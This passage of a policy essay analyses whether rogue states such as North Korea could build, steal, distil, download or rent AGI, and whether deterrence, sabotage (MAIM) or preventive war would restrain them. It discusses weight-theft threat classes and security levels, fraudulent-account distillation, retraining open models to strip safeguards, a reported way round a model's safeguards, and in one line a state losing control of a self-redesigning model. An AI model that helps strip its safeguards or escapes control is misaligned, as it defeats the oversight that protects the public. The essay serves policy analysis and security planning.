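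Kim, a professor of international relations at Seoul National University, concludes that North Korea can't develop cutting-edge models because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. He is still concerned, since limited AI can make existing weapons more dangerous. In October 2026 North Korea demonstrated drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles equipped with small AI models.

To get some idea of how far North Korea is from the frontier, suppose it has 1,000 graphics cards, an invented number, and each does a twentieth of the work of an H200, which is about right for an older gaming card. Together they would equal 50 H200s. Colossus had 275,000, or 5,500 times as many, so a training run that took Colossus 90 days would take North Korea about 1,350 years. With 100,000 cards it would still take nearly 14 years. Real cards would do worse because they have little memory and slow connections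 to one another.

### What could change the order

American policy could help China catch up. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips there. McGuire calculated that selling three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If four large companies shared the chips, each could build a data centre bigger than Colossus was when McGuire wrote.

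The United States might also slow its own companies down for safety reasons. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that China would then be less likely to take the lead than many people assume. If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. Limits on American companies' compute would shrink their lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

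A rogue state would need a much bigger change, most plausibly algorithms that make training cheaper. In January 2025, DeepSeek gave people a reason to expect such algorithms when it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute instead of replacing it. A discovery that made training ten times cheaper would help OpenAI as well as North Korea.

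This is a good reason to think that North Korea won't build AGI first, but a weaker reason to think that it never could. AGI is a fixed level of ability, so North Korea could reach it long after the leaders had moved on. Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year. After just under eight years, those 1,000 graphics cards could achieve as much in 90 days as Colossus could at the end of 2025. If the first AGI took ten times as much computation as Colossus could do in 90 days, the wait would be about two years longer. North Korea might then build an AGI roughly ten years after the leaders, provided that it learned of the better methods and that progress never slowed. Those are large assumptions, but they leave North Korea with some chance of building an AGI.

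A hidden stock of chips could shorten the wait. Chinese companies have shown that it's possible to obtain a large one. McGuire says that Huawei illicitly obtained nearly three million AI processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's recent B300 chip at roughly $40,000, so 100,000 of them would cost about $4 billion. A government that has stolen billions in cryptocurrency might be able to afford that. It would be harder to import, power and cool that many chips without foreign intelligence agencies noticing.

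The remaining possibility is help from a patron. Kim reports that Russia has given North Korea military equipment and experience of drone warfare, and that North Korea could learn about AI from China through joint research and researcher exchanges. Neither patron is known to have given it large numbers of frontier chips. Russia has few to spare, and Chinese companies constantly complain that they don't have enough. To give North Korea as much computing power as Colossus had in 2025, China would have to hand over nearly a third of Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips. Giving North Korea a finished model would take far fewer chips, since running a model takes much less compute than training it.

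## Whether a state that cannot build AGI could steal, copy or rent it

North Korea probably can't build a frontier model, but it might not have to. Once somebody else has an AGI, a government that can't build one might steal the weights, download an equally good rival model, train its own model on the AGI's answers, or open an account under a false name. The route would determine what it ended up with and for how long.

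### What it takes to protect model weights

A model's weights are the obvious thing to steal, because they hold the result of the developer's expensive work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that reproducing a model requires the same kind of compute, data and training methods that its developer had. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and enough compute to run the model. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The developer could not see what the stolen copy was doing or refuse a request made to it.

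RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack, including software exploits, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should usually stop attackers of the matching class and every weaker one.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
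|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a watch on every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees | Few people with access to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
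| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model; eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly the attacker wants the weights. SL4 defends against operations that a top cyber power can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 defends against the handful it cares about most. RAND doesn't assign North Korea to a class, but it cites a defector's old claim that the regime spent perhaps $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. The regime's hackers have stolen billions of dollars since. Most of their operations probably fall under SL4. They would presumably make their greatest effort to steal an AGI, but that effort may still fall short of China's, so SL4 might be enough to stop North Korea but not China.

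Limiting how fast data can leave, for example, gives a company time to notice a theft. RAND says frontier models take up terabytes of storage. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If the hardware limited the flow to one megabyte per second, copying would take 23 days. But the limit would also apply to the model's answers to customers, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether it could stop thieves without harming legitimate use.

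An attacker can also keep trying. RAND's estimates of what each class can do are for a single operation, and if each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 64%. (This treats the attempts as independent. In practice a failed one might alert the company, or teach the attacker something.)

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that made the theft a priority.

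### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, finds that the leading companies seem to be at about SL3, which means their defences are better suited to stopping criminals and disloyal employees than to stopping foreign governments.

The companies' own policies are consistent with this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies covered the security of weights by August 2025, but those policies vary. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, with roughly SL4 for when AI carries out AI research almost without people. The company describes these levels as recommendations, not commitments. Anthropic has said that it meets its own standard, which should stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated. Neither company claimed that it could keep out a determined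 state.

No developer has publicly confirmed that a state copied the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and in early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks began with someone the developer had given the weights to.

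I don't think the lack of a confirmed theft is very reassuring. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Hackers have already broken into AI companies. In 2023, one reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology.

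A top cyber power could probably steal a frontier model's weights if it tried hard enough. North Korea might manage it too. Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning that it could do so easily is less certain now that companies have improved their security, although those improvements mostly protect against weaker attackers.

### Downloading an open-weight model

A state can download an open-weight model without having to steal it. It then has a permanent copy that it can run without an internet connection and retrain to remove the safeguards. Sanctions may make the download illegal, but that won't deter a government that already evades sanctions on much bulkier goods.

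A state that relied on open-weight models would have to wait for them to catch up with the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on hacking tasks. If that pattern held and a company finished an AGI in January, anyone could download an equally capable one between May and August.

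Suppose that open release raised the rogue state's chance of getting AGI from 2%, as in the invented example at the start, to 50%, with the remaining doubt about whether it had the chips. Its total risk would be 10%, over six times the great power's 1.6%. But by then everyone defending against it would have an AGI too, and most would have a better one. If that cut the possible harm to a tenth, the rogue state's total would be 1%. Anyone who ranks rogue states low because they can't get AGI is therefore assuming that nobody will publish one, or that a published one won't run on the chips these states have.

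The lag may already be longer than it looks, because public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, as they did with DeepSeek's. It could also grow if developers choose not to publish their weights. A company with an AGI could earn a great deal by renting it out, and its government might forbid it to release the weights. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so the decision may fall to the Chinese government, which would have a strong reason to prevent release if it thought AGI would determine who wins wars.

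However, a state would need only one developer to publish its model. If ten developers had comparable models and each independently had a 10% chance of publishing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. A developer also can't recall a published model after discovering that it is dangerous.

### What Kimsuky was running

North Korean hackers already use open models. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, published an analysis of servers it attributes to Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency. The hackers had installed three free programs for running language models on their own machines. They had set up at least one of these to answer questions using a collection of documents, and Genians thinks hackers could use this to find valuable material in stolen data. They had also collected speech-recognition software, which could do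 the same for recordings, and components for building AI agents.

Running a model locally keeps the questions hidden from foreign companies, but the hackers also used ChatGPT. They typed a question in Korean, put it through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. Perhaps their own models weren't good enough, or they just found ChatGPT more convenient.

Genians found no large training datasets, no models built by the group, and no other sign that the group was training models. Genians did find many Korean-language tutorials, some for beginners, and concluded that the group was learning to use existing AI in its attacks.

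The attribution is based partly on North Korean spellings in what the hackers typed and partly on techniques that researchers had already linked to the group. Genians sells the security product it recommends in its analysis, so it has something to gain from alarming readers, but its findings are fairly modest. These servers aren't evidence of what other North Korean units have. Still, a group that had a stolen frontier model would have little reason to save tutorials on running a free one.

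### Training a model on another model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies were trying to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using software tools.

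Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The result is a model with some of the original's abilities and probably few of its safeguards. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much the model improves, and that the improvement probably varies with the copier's own skill. This matters a good deal for North Korea, whose programmers have much less experience than MiniMax's.

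Distillation also needs a model to start from. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), they would total 32 billion tokens, whereas developers have trained large models from scratch on more than ten trillion. The copied answers can only improve a model that already knows a lot, but a state can download such a model for free.

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for the export controls it favours. A rough calculation suggests that this is only partly true. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for every weight in use and every token. For a model that uses 40 billion of its weights at a time:

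6 × 40 billion × 32 billion ≈ 8 × 10^21 operations

North Korea's 1,000 old graphics cards from the earlier example could do this in less than five days if they ran as efficiently as the chips in a large data centre. They would be slower because each has too little memory for a model of that size, but the job would still be feasible if it took ten or even a hundred times as long. Anthropic describes another method, in which the copier uses Claude to write thousands of tasks and then has its own model practise on them. This takes much more compute because the model has to attempt each task many times, so the shortage of chips would be a serious obstacle.

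Distilling a model requires querying it, so if a company kept its AGI for its own researchers, a rogue state would have to wait for a public version or for a Chinese company to copy it first.

### Smuggled chips and seized data centres

A state that steals, downloads or distils a model still has to run it, but running a single copy doesn't take much hardware. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them could hold a two-terabyte model. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly $40,000 per chip, the eight would cost about $320,000. Future models may be much larger, and a regime that wanted thousands of AI scientists would need far more than one server. But a few dozen servers would be much easier to smuggle than the 100,000 chips that a big training run would need.

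Export controls are limited as a defence against rogue states because they work best against actors that need enormous numbers of chips to build a frontier model. Building one was the route North Korea was least likely to take.

A government might also seize chips that are already in its country. American companies build large data centres abroad, and Amodei fears that non-democratic hosts could take them over. If a seized data centre had been running a model for customers, the model's weights would probably be there too. RAND included military takeover in its list of attacks, and warned that companies would find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services use the state's power against organisations there.

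One defence is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is using them, so a soldier standing next to the machine couldn't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it should be adopted next, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. The owner could also shut the machines down remotely and recall its engineers.

The more likely danger is that an American company builds a data centre in a friendly country whose government later falls, since none is going to build one in North Korea. Something similar happened with fighter jets in Iran, which received 79 American F-14s before the 1979 revolution. The Islamic Republic kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled and home-made parts. They remained useful against Iraq in the 1980s, though Iran never got a better model.

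### Renting under a false name

A state that rents can use the best model on sale without owning any chips. The resellers' networks and Kimsuky's use of ChatGPT show that false or borrowed identities are good enough to get access for everyday tasks. A state may also be able to get access to a restricted model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. There is no report that the group took the weights.

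If a state rents AGI, however, the supplier can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close the account. With Fable 5, one of its most capable models, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards.

A state that rents a model can also lose access suddenly, for reasons unrelated to that state. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, while its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

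*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) explained that the government acted after a trusted partner, Amazon, reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. There was also a fear, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse such models. Some American organisations got Mythos back on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

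*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order as a direct exercise of the power Washington has over any AI company. A ruler who relied on a rented AGI would have to expect a similar order in a crisis, when he would most want the AGI.

The episode gives less reason to expect that a supplier would catch an impostor. Anthropic shut out everybody, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it may not recognise a North Korean with a stolen American identity either. The order also could only affect people using the models through a supplier. Anyone who had copied the weights in early June could have kept using them throughout the shutdown.

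### A copy that ages

Someone who steals an AGI can run it at once, using what it has already learned, and can make small changes, such as training it for a particular task or connecting it to new tools. Producing a more capable successor takes researchers, experiments and usually another large training run, and the developer is working on the next version in the meantime.

If the open-weight lag held, a state that stole the world's best model on the day of its release would be only four to seven months ahead of a state that waited to download an equally good one. The theft would give it a far greater advantage if nobody published an AGI-level model, since it might then be the only rogue state that had one.

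How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on what the regime wants to do with it. In hacking, defenders with newer models can find and repair the flaws that an old one would exploit. A pathogen designed with an old model would be no less deadly once better models existed, although a better model might help to produce a vaccine sooner. The regime could also use its stolen AGI to help steal a newer one, which would probably be the cheapest way for a state with few chips to keep up. But the company it attacked would have just been through one theft and could defend itself with a newer model.

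### Whether a stolen AGI could improve itself

An AGI can by definition do most of what a skilled AI researcher does. A regime short of specialists could therefore use a stolen model to develop that model's successor, rather than relying on its own engineers as I have assumed so far. The stolen technology might then not become outdated at all.

The trouble is that AI researchers run on chips, and so do their experiments. Suppose that the speed of research depends on compute in this way:

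speed ∝ C^b

Here *C* is the compute available and *b* measures how much extra compute speeds up research. Nobody knows the true value of *b*. Suppose the state has a thousandth of the leader's compute. If *b* is 1, so that doubling the chips doubles the speed, the state's research goes 1,000 times slower than the leader's. If *b* is only 0.3, perhaps because large numbers of AI researchers duplicate one another's work, it still goes about eight times slower.

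Training a new model from scratch would be harder still. The 1,000 graphics cards in the earlier example would need about 1,350 years to match a 90-day run on Colossus. Even if the AGI made training 100 times more efficient, the run would take more than 13 years. Improving the existing model, for instance by training it further on difficult problems, would be more practical, but it's unclear how far that could go.

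The thief's shortage of chips could matter less and less if the stolen AGI finds better methods that let the same chips do more research. Whether this happens depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes the AGI two years, and each doubling then lets it do research twice as fast. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third takes about 13, and progress becomes explosive within eight years. If every doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes three years, the third takes four and a half, and progress keeps slowing.

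The same arithmetic applies to the company that built the AGI, which started earlier and has a thousand times the compute. If a state that stole the model could make explosive progress with it, the company should get there long before. Self-improvement is therefore an unlikely way for a rogue state to overtake the leaders, though the state could still cause harm by losing control of a model that redesigned itself.

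A thief would gain on the leader only if the leader stopped. A company might pause because its newest model frightened it, as OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, while a thief who feared for his regime might carry on. At an eighth of the leader's normal speed, he would make up about three weeks during a six-month pause.

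## Whether a rogue state could be deterred

A rogue state that stole, copied or rented an AGI would still face governments able to destroy it. If its ruler understood that and wanted to survive, their threats might deter him from the worst uses of the AGI, making his conditional risk lower than his reputation suggests. Some people think such rulers are too reckless or deluded for threats to work. Others think they are brutal but careful about their own survival, since a dictator who wasn't would not last long.

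In the simplest account of deterrence, a ruler holds back if:

q × P > G

Here *q* is the ruler's estimate of the chance that his enemies will identify and punish him, *P* is how much he would lose if punished, and *G* is what he would gain from the attack. If *P* is 100, because he would lose his rule and probably his life, and *G* is 5, then any chance of punishment above 5% will stop him. But a ruler who expects to lose power anyway has less left to lose. If he thinks he has only a one in ten chance of surviving, *P* falls to 10, and he holds back only if he thinks punishment is more likely than not.

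### Waltz and Sagan

Long before anyone asked whether a rogue state with AGI could be deterred, political scientists debated the same question about nuclear weapons. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, was optimistic. He thought the bomb makes its owners careful, especially weak states, because they could lose everything and gain little in a war with another nuclear state. A ruler doesn't need to be wise to see this, only to care about what he could lose.

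"Rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule," Waltz wrote, and his examples were the supposed madmen of his day. Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered members of tribes he disliked, but he quickly stopped goading Britain when it looked as though British troops might come. Muammar Qaddafi of Libya accepted mediation by other Arab leaders after Egypt bombed one of his air bases in 1977.

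Waltz also doubted that nuclear blackmail works, which is relevant to the fear that a rogue state would use AGI for extortion. President Truman's threats may have got Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in 1946, but only the United States had the bomb then. President Eisenhower's may have helped to end the Korean War in 1953, after America had already lost many soldiers there. Without a nuclear monopoly or heavy losses in a war already under way, Waltz thought, nobody believes the threat, because carrying it out would be too dangerous. A ruler who threatened to release a plague unless sanctions ended would be hard to believe for the same reason. A threat to black out a city is easier to believe, because he would risk less.

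China's history supports Waltz's argument. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the American government seriously considered crippling the nuclear programme of Mao's revolutionary regime in the early 1960s. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war.

Scott Sagan replies to Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book they later published together. He assumes that leaders intend to act rationally, but points out that military organisations handle the weapons. Large organisations follow routines, search for information where they have searched before, and contain units that compete with one another. Deterrence is stable only if nobody starts a preventive war while a rival is still building its weapons, both sides can retaliate after a surprise attack, and nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without permission. Sagan expects organisations to fall short on all three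 conditions, especially in new nuclear states where the army rules or civilians barely control it. For example, a government that fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty rather than competence.

His argument applies well to AGI. Threats can change a ruler's decisions without making his engineers any more competent. Even if Kim Jong Un never intended to release a pathogen, one of his laboratories might still leak it.

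Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, agree that nuclear weapons have made governments more cautious, but they have less confidence in dictators who face few checks and may act out of paranoia or revenge. They also describe a "personalist paradox" in which such dictators are more likely to start a forbidden weapons programme, because nobody at home can stop them, but less likely to finish it, because their bureaucracies are too weak. North Korea nevertheless finished its programme. However, one of the book's main examples of recklessness is India, a democracy, which in 2019 became the first nuclear power to bomb the undisputed territory of another.

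### How rogue states have behaved

Caprioli and Trumbore (2005), in *Rhetoric versus Reality*, tested the belief that rogue states are unusually aggressive. They counted as rogues the states that American policymakers had consistently called rogues since 1980, along with others with the characteristics the label is supposed to describe. They then compared this group's record of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, with that of other states. The rogue states were no more likely than others to get into such disputes, to start them or to use force first.

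This is good evidence against the idea that these governments habitually attack their neighbours. But they may have held back because they were weak, and AGI might change that. The study also compared the group as a whole, so the average could hide one very dangerous member, and a count of disputes between states leaves out sponsorship of terrorists. The result may also depend heavily on which states are counted as rogue. In *Identifying 'Rogue' States and Testing their Interstate Conflict Behavior* (2003), Caprioli and Trumbore had picked them out by sexual inequality, ethnic discrimination and repression at home, which may not produce the same list.

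North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and has never used one in war, but it has continued its smaller attacks. In 2010 an international investigation blamed it for sinking a South Korean warship, the *Cheonan*, and killing 46 sailors. Later that year it shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. In 2017 its agents apparently used VX, a nerve agent, to kill Kim Jong Un's half-brother at an airport in Malaysia. The government seems to know roughly how far it can go. Political scientists call this pattern the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that both fear a nuclear war may feel freer to fight on a small scale.

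Other governments have used weapons of mass destruction, mostly against people who couldn't reply in kind. Saddam Hussein's Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Iraq still had chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, but the dozens of missiles it fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia carried ordinary explosives. The United States had warned Iraq of severe retaliation, and Israel was thought to have nuclear weapons. Deterrence is the obvious explanation, though American air attacks and the difficulty of building a reliable chemical warhead may have contributed.

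Syria is a less comforting example. President Obama said in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and a year later the Assad government killed hundreds of people with sarin outside Damascus. When American strikes seemed imminent, the government agreed to give up its declared stockpile, but it used sarin again in 2017. Assad seems to have been testing what he could get away with. He responded to the threat of punishment, as Waltz would expect, but he repeatedly judged that he could bear the consequences.

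The Soviet Union was a great power, but its biological weapons programme is the best precedent for a state that cheats on an agreement about AGI. It signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The Soviet government never used the weapons in war, apparently because it was deterred or because plague is useless to an army. Yet in 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it. No foreign threat would have prevented this accident, which is the kind of failure Sagan describes.

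### Whether a regime would arm terrorists

A ruler who feared retaliation might try to avoid it by giving a weapon to a terrorist group. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that this makes sense only if he expects to remain anonymous, because a ruler who didn't care about retaliation could attack directly. They therefore asked how often investigators work out who was behind an attack.

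No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so this evidence on how often attackers are identified comes from a decade of data on ordinary terrorism. According to a review by Leah (2013) in *Article Review 25*, investigators identified the attackers in only 40 to 45% of all cases. Governments try much harder when more people die, and investigators identified the attackers in about 73% of the attacks that killed at least 100 people. For attacks that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally, the figure was 36 out of 37, or 97%.

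Lieber and Press then considered how investigators would identify the group's sponsor. A government would entrust such a weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), their blog post about the article, suggested that a government might blame a rogue faction of its own security forces. Press replied with a prediction that an adviser who proposed this plan to Iran's Supreme Leader would be hanged. Leah raised the harder problem that the material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

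The argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, but most of its second half does not apply to AGI. Nuclear material can be traced to the reactor it came from, whereas a copied file carries no such trace, and the list of possible sources could be long. If a cult used a model to design a pathogen, it might have got the weights from North Korea, from a criminal, or from an open-weight release. If the model was stolen from an American company, investigators might trace it back to that company. A regime that made the pathogen itself and handed it over would run a risk closer to the one Lieber and Press describe.

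### What so few cases can show

*Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. However, each year without a catastrophe seems to support Waltz, even if the danger is considerable.

North Korea has gone about 20 years without using a nuclear weapon. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only an annual chance of use above 14%, since even at 14% a country would go 20 years without using one about one time in 20. Combining the records of all nuclear-armed countries gives roughly 500 country-years without use since Nagasaki. This lowers the limit to about 0.6% a year, but it assumes that North Korea is no more likely to use a nuclear weapon than a country like France. Even at 0.6%, if each of the nine nuclear states ran that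 risk independently, an attack by at least one of them would be more likely than not within 20 years.

During these years, no nuclear-armed dictator was about to lose power to a foreign army, the situation in which deterrence is most likely to fail. Narang and Sagan mention a similar possibility, that no nuclear state has yet faced a threat serious enough to make it consider using its weapons.

The record is fairly strong evidence that these rulers are not suicidal, since a suicidal ruler would have had many opportunities to act. But it is weak evidence about rare events, which matter a great deal when a single one could kill millions.

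### What AGI would change

AGI could lower *q*, the chance of punishment, by making attacks harder to trace. The 97% figure comes mostly from attacks with bombs and guns, and pathogens have been much harder to trace. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name the scientist it blamed, and governments still disagree about the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19. A regime that released an engineered virus might reasonably hope that nobody would ever prove it was responsible.

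A rogue state couldn't count on hiding its role in an attack, because investigators would have AGI too, and probably a better one. It would also be an early suspect in any unexplained epidemic. Waltz argued that if somebody else attacked anonymously, the victim might blame a nuclear-armed Libya and strike it. A regime with a reputation for recklessness therefore has some reason to fear retaliation for other people's attacks as well as its own.

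Even an attacker that is identified may not be punished severely. South Korea answered the sinking of the *Cheonan* mainly by cutting trade with North Korea. If a ruler thinks there is a 90% chance that his enemies will identify him but only a 10% chance that they will then do anything serious, *q*, the chance of serious punishment, is 9%. That would still deter him from an attack that gained him little, but perhaps not from one he thought would save his regime.

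Speed is a separate problem, because AI-run hacking could disable a power grid before anyone had decided how to respond. The threat of retaliation would remain mostly intact, since a missile submarine can strike back the following week. But mistakes would become more likely, because leaders will have less time to find out what has happened and may let machines make some of the decisions. In *Technology Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Acton counts non-nuclear technologies that can threaten nuclear forces among the less familiar causes of escalation. If North Korean hackers interfered with the satellites that warn of a missile attack, Washington might think Russia was preparing one.

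Amodei fears that powerful AI could defeat deterrence by never giving the victim a clear reason to retaliate. A country might come under foreign control through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no moment when a nuclear response would seem appropriate. Even an open drone attack might fall between a conventional attack and a nuclear one, and the attacker could gamble that nobody would start a nuclear war over it.

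Amodei's scenario of a gradual takeover is plausible, since North Korea already keeps its attacks below the level that would start a war. But taking over a country this way would require millions of AI workers and a long time undetected, and a sanctioned state has few chips to run them on. Its victims could also respond without nuclear war, by cutting its internet connections, expelling its agents or seizing its money. The scenario therefore fits China much better than North Korea.

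The same is true of his other argument, that AI might undermine nuclear forces directly by finding submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons, or blinding the warning satellites. Hendrycks and colleagues add that it might locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work. James Fearon's objection that an attacker could never properly test such a plan applies to any state. A small state would also struggle to destroy the submarines it found. North Korea has nothing like the number of ships and missiles it would need to destroy every American submarine at sea.

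AGI may weaken North Korea's deterrent more than America's. If AGI let the United States find all of Kim's missile launchers, he would have to worry about losing them in a surprise attack. Narang and Sagan describe the "use them or lose them" fear that small arsenals produce in a crisis. Kim might then fire early, or hand launch authority to officers or machines in case he was killed. American AGI could therefore make North Korea's existing weapons more dangerous even if North Korea had no AGI itself.

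Amodei admits that these methods may not work, but says the stakes are too high to assume they won't. He recommends making nuclear forces more secure, though nobody knows which defences would hold against a powerful AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring states from building advanced AI, rather than from using it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

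Suppose the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence. China would be in danger whether the programme succeeded or the Americans lost control of the result, so it would have a strong reason to sabotage the programme before it finished. The Americans would be in the same position if China tried. Once each government expected the other to sabotage its programme, neither would have much to gain from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are easy to damage. Putting one deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

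They describe a ladder of possible attacks. The first two columns below follow their example, and the third applies each step to a small state running a stolen model.

| Step | Examples | Effect on a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Might reveal the theft |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Would slow the state's work, but the model is already trained |
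| Open cyberattack | Disrupting a data centre or power plant, deleting code | Works only where hackers can get in, and might miss a copy |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | Destroys chips that are hard to replace, but not copies kept elsewhere |
| Wider hostilities | Large-scale attacks, threats to things unrelated to AI | Becomes ordinary deterrence |

The main objections to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) concern detection and escalation. Mutual assured destruction relies on the victim retaliating after a nuclear attack, which everyone would notice. MAIM requires a government to notice a dangerous project early enough to stop it. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what it is computing, and a training run for a new chatbot may look much like one intended to achieve dominance. A breakthrough in methods might not be visible. If the last stage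 took two months and a rival's spies reported every three months, sabotage could come too late.

A government that worries about acting too late will be tempted to act early, on poor evidence. Its victim might then mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are so unpredictable that some kinds of sabotage could go unnoticed. For the same reason, a company could blame a foreign enemy for its own bug.

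Proponents of deterrence by sabotage want governments to agree in advance what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a project broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets. These measures would help, but they require a lot of cooperation between governments that are threatening to sabotage each other's most valuable projects.

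MAIM was not meant for rogue states. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it "requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors", and they rely on controls over chips and weights to keep small pariah states from acquiring those capabilities. Judging from the table, a better reason than irrationality for excluding these states is that MAIM threatens a long, expensive project with many weak points, and a state that has stolen a finished model no longer needs such a project. Foreign governments could set the state back by destroying its few servers, but they would first have to find them, and if the thief was North Korea, they would be bombing a country with nuclear weapons.

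### Preventive war

Fear of a rogue state can lead other states to attack it, killing people even if the rogue state does nothing. Christopher Preble explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2005) that George W. Bush regarded rogue states as the chief threat to world order and meant to change their behaviour or remove them. Bush called the policy pre-emption, but in Waltz's terms it was closer to prevention, because pre-emption means striking an enemy who is about to attack.

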